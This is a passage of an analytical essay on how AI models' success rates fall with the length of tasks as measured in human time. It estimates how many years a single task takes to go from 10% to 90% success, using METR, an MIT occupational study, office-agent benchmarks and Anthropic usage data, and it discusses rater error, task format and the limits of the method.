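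For the best models, the log-odds of success fell by 0.308 with each tenfold increase in task length. At that slope, going from 10 to 90 percent success takes 47 doublings, or 10.7 years, which is the more consistent estimate. The fit also gives the yearly gain in log-odds directly, as 0.411. Going from 10 to 90 percent requires a gain of 4.39, which at that rate again takes 10.7 years. The statistical error in the yearly gain allows a range of 9.8 to 11.8 years.

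The rise from 60% to 70% on 1.5-hour tasks implies that going from 10% to 90% would take a little over 12 years. This is more a check on the arithmetic than independent evidence, because both success rates come from the same fitted model. However, separate fits for each quarter followed the line reasonably well.

Mertens and colleagues do not calculate a 10–90 interval. Applying the formula to their results requires assuming that the log-odds keep rising at a constant pace well beyond the range they observed. Their fitted success rates run from 44% on tasks of about five days to 67% on tasks of about six minutes, only about a fifth of the distance from 10% to 90% in log-odds.

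Extended in both directions, the line for 1.5-hour tasks reaches 10% in January 2018, 50% in spring 2023 and 90% in autumn 2028. The 2018 date is not believable, because the models of 2019 and 2020 could do software tasks of only a few seconds. If models first reached 10% in 2022 and the later part of the line is right, the rise from 10% to 90% takes less than seven years. Either progress before 2023 was faster than the line implies, or some raters accept poor answers, which keeps the measured success rate from falling as low as it should.

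The later part could also be wrong. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, but they call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. On the other hand, the newest models in their data date from August 2025, so we can't tell from it whether any acceleration since then has extended to office work.

### Flat averages can hide fast transitions

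The average in the MIT study, like a benchmark's score, could rise slowly even if each task went from failure to success within months. A worker whose job depended on one of those tasks would then experience a sudden change. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to go from performing poorly to outperforming workers on a narrow set of tasks within a year. Their averages support this for broad groups of tasks, such as the job families in their data, but not for a single task.

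The flattening formula applies to the yearly gain in log-odds as well as to the slope. The next table applies it to the gain of 0.411, assuming that differences in difficulty between tasks persist as models improve.

| Standard deviation of log-odds between tasks of the same length | 10–90 interval for one task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 years |
| 1 | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 6.9 years |
| 2.7, as for GPT-5.2 on Thinkingbox's business tasks | 5.7 years |
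| 5, as for GPT-5 on METR's software tasks | 3.4 years |

The Thinkingbox row is the closest comparison because it also covers business tasks, although its tasks involve agents using tools. The MIT study does not describe having the same model answer the same example more than once, so its own spread is unknown. For these figures, Zhao's model gives an upper limit of about 7.5 years, but much shorter intervals fit equally well.

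Mixing strict and lenient raters also flattens the average in the same way. If the same manager reviews every attempt, acceptance can rise quickly once answers meet that manager's standard, which can make the interval shorter. But if any experienced worker might review the answer, their disagreements are part of the success rate, and removing them would give the wrong interval.

Random errors in the ratings also make the measured rise slower than the real one. Suppose raters accept 20% of unusable answers and reject 10% of usable ones. A rise in acceptance from 60% to 70% would then mean the share of usable answers had risen from 57% to 71%. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% usable would take 8.7 years instead of 12.4. The measured acceptance rate would always stay between 20% and 90%.

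A low pass mark does not explain the flat curve, however. Raising the rating required for success from 8 to 9 made the curve slightly flatter, reducing its slope from 0.26 to 0.21 per tenfold increase in task length.

### Errors in human times do not shorten the interval

Raters may badly misjudge how long a task takes, which would make length look less important than it is. Mertens and colleagues tested this with a simulation that started from the steeper slope they had found in METR's data, then added errors to the task times. The median error had to reach a factor of 5.5 before the slope fell to 0.27. METR's experts are typically off by a factor of about two, so bad guesses probably explain only part of the difference in slope.

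Even large errors would barely change the interval, because they reduce the slope and the doubling time together. A survey with no questions about task length would still have shown success rising at almost the same speed.

The flat curve is more likely due to the format of the tasks. GPT-5 was told to write scenarios where a good answer would fit in three pages, whether the underlying work took five minutes or a week. A model asked to design the leadership program writes an outline, without interviewing managers, negotiating with the union or revising the plan after a failed pilot. So a task that takes a person longer doesn't necessarily give the model more steps at which to fail.

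Mertens and colleagues point out that 84% of the answers were under 600 words, so the 700-word limit rarely cut them short. But the models knew the limit and had instructions to be concise, so this doesn't show what they would have written without the limit.

Results for computing jobs also suggest that task format matters. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.09 per doubling, less than a sixth of METR's 0.6. These jobs are the closest in subject to METR's tasks, so subject matter alone can't explain the gap. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work may matter most, because METR's software tasks have more definite right answers than typical office work. That difference, along with METR's automatic scoring, might still explain some of the gap.

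Correcting for the format would mean replacing these tasks, which require only 700 words, with tasks in which an agent does the whole job. The new tasks would need their own success rates, so the correction would not give a better interval for the short answers.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks closer to the whole job. Its 100 tasks require agents to produce or edit documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and a program checks the files. People took a measured average of 2.3 hours per task. Both people and AI scored lower on tasks that took people longer, but scores fell more sharply for AI. The best model scored 17.9 out of 100, compared with 27.8 for the best human attempts.

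This suggests that length matters more when an agent has to carry out the work, though Zhou and colleagues give partial credit and do not report a slope in log-odds. They also tested only five models, all Chinese, and not the strongest available. The tools made a large difference. With the same model, an agent that could write code scored 14.4, while one that could only operate the screen scored 0.8.

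### Human time as a guide in other fields

METR studied when length predicts difficulty before the MIT study did. In July 2025, it compared time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and website use. Software and reasoning benchmarks had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

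METR includes a benchmark only if its slope is at least 0.25 per doubling of task length. At that minimum, going from 10% to 90% success takes 17.6 doublings of the horizon, a 200,000-fold increase. No benchmark has tasks spanning that range, so most of the calculation would rest on untested task lengths.

Video understanding fell below the minimum. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolates that its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is relevant to the question. Each doubling of the relevant part's length lowered success by 0.9 percentage points, with an error range that included zero.

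METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps because the questions stay about the same length. Video length also isn't a good measure of how long a person would need, since someone looking for one scene can skip the rest. The MIT tasks are similar to the video questions in that the prompt and answer are short however long the task takes a person.

Price can be an equally poor predictor of success. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relationship between a job's price and the success of OpenAI's o1 model. The relationship between success and the time a task takes humans can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the questions that take humans longer were harder for weaker models but barely harder for the best ones. A slope measured on old models may therefore not apply to the models that eventually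 reach 90 percent success.

In real use of AI, success falls with task length at a rate between METR's and MIT's. Anthropic (2026) analysed a sample from November 2025, when most use was of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In requests that businesses sent through its API, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, a drop of very roughly 0.2 log-odds per doubling of task length. In ordinary chats, success fell much more slowly, perhaps because users could correct mistakes and break the work into smaller steps.

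The next table puts these slopes in a common form. The last column shows a model's predicted success rate on a task ten times as long as one it completes 60% of the time. The video and business-request slopes are approximate because both come from comparing broad groups of task lengths.

| Work | Slope per doubling | Success on a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 0.60 | 17% |
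| Business requests to Claude | about 0.2 | about 45% |
| Video questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 0.14 | about 50% |
| MIT: personal care and service | 0.12 | 50% |
| MIT: computer and mathematical | 0.09 | 53% |
| MIT: all occupations | 0.08 | 53% |
| MIT: office and administrative support | 0.04 | 57% |

Personal care had the steepest slope of the 22 job families in the MIT study, but even that slope was less than half of METR's minimum. In about half of the families, including legal work, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

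### When not to use the method

If most models have a slope below 0.25, their time horizons and doubling times should not be used to describe progress. For the best models of August 2025, for example, the MIT fit implies an 80% horizon of two and a half minutes and a 50% horizon of 1,300 hours (more than seven months of full-time work), and a manager could not use either figure to decide which tasks to delegate.

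Dividing 4.39 by the monthly gain in log-odds still gives an estimate of the 10–90 interval from success rates alone. This requires a fixed set of tasks, a clear, unchanging pass mark, and success rates that have already moved through a good part of the range. The MIT data meet the first two conditions reasonably well but not the third, so the estimate of 10.7 years is more a description of the recent pace than a forecast.

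Some scores can't give an interval by either route. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work that takes experts seven hours on average, measures how often a model's output beats a human expert's. A 50% win rate means the model is about as good as the expert, not that half its work is usable. A model could produce usable work every time and still never win 90% of the comparisons. Partial-credit scores like those of Zhou and colleagues have a similar problem, since an average of 50 could mean every file was half right or half the files were perfect.

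Usage data are also unsuitable because, as Anthropic notes, people choose which tasks to bring to Claude and may bring harder ones when a better model appears. The measured success rate could then stay at 60% for years while the models' success on any fixed task rose from 10% to 90%. Claude also estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the task had succeeded, so a new version could change those estimates as well as the work.
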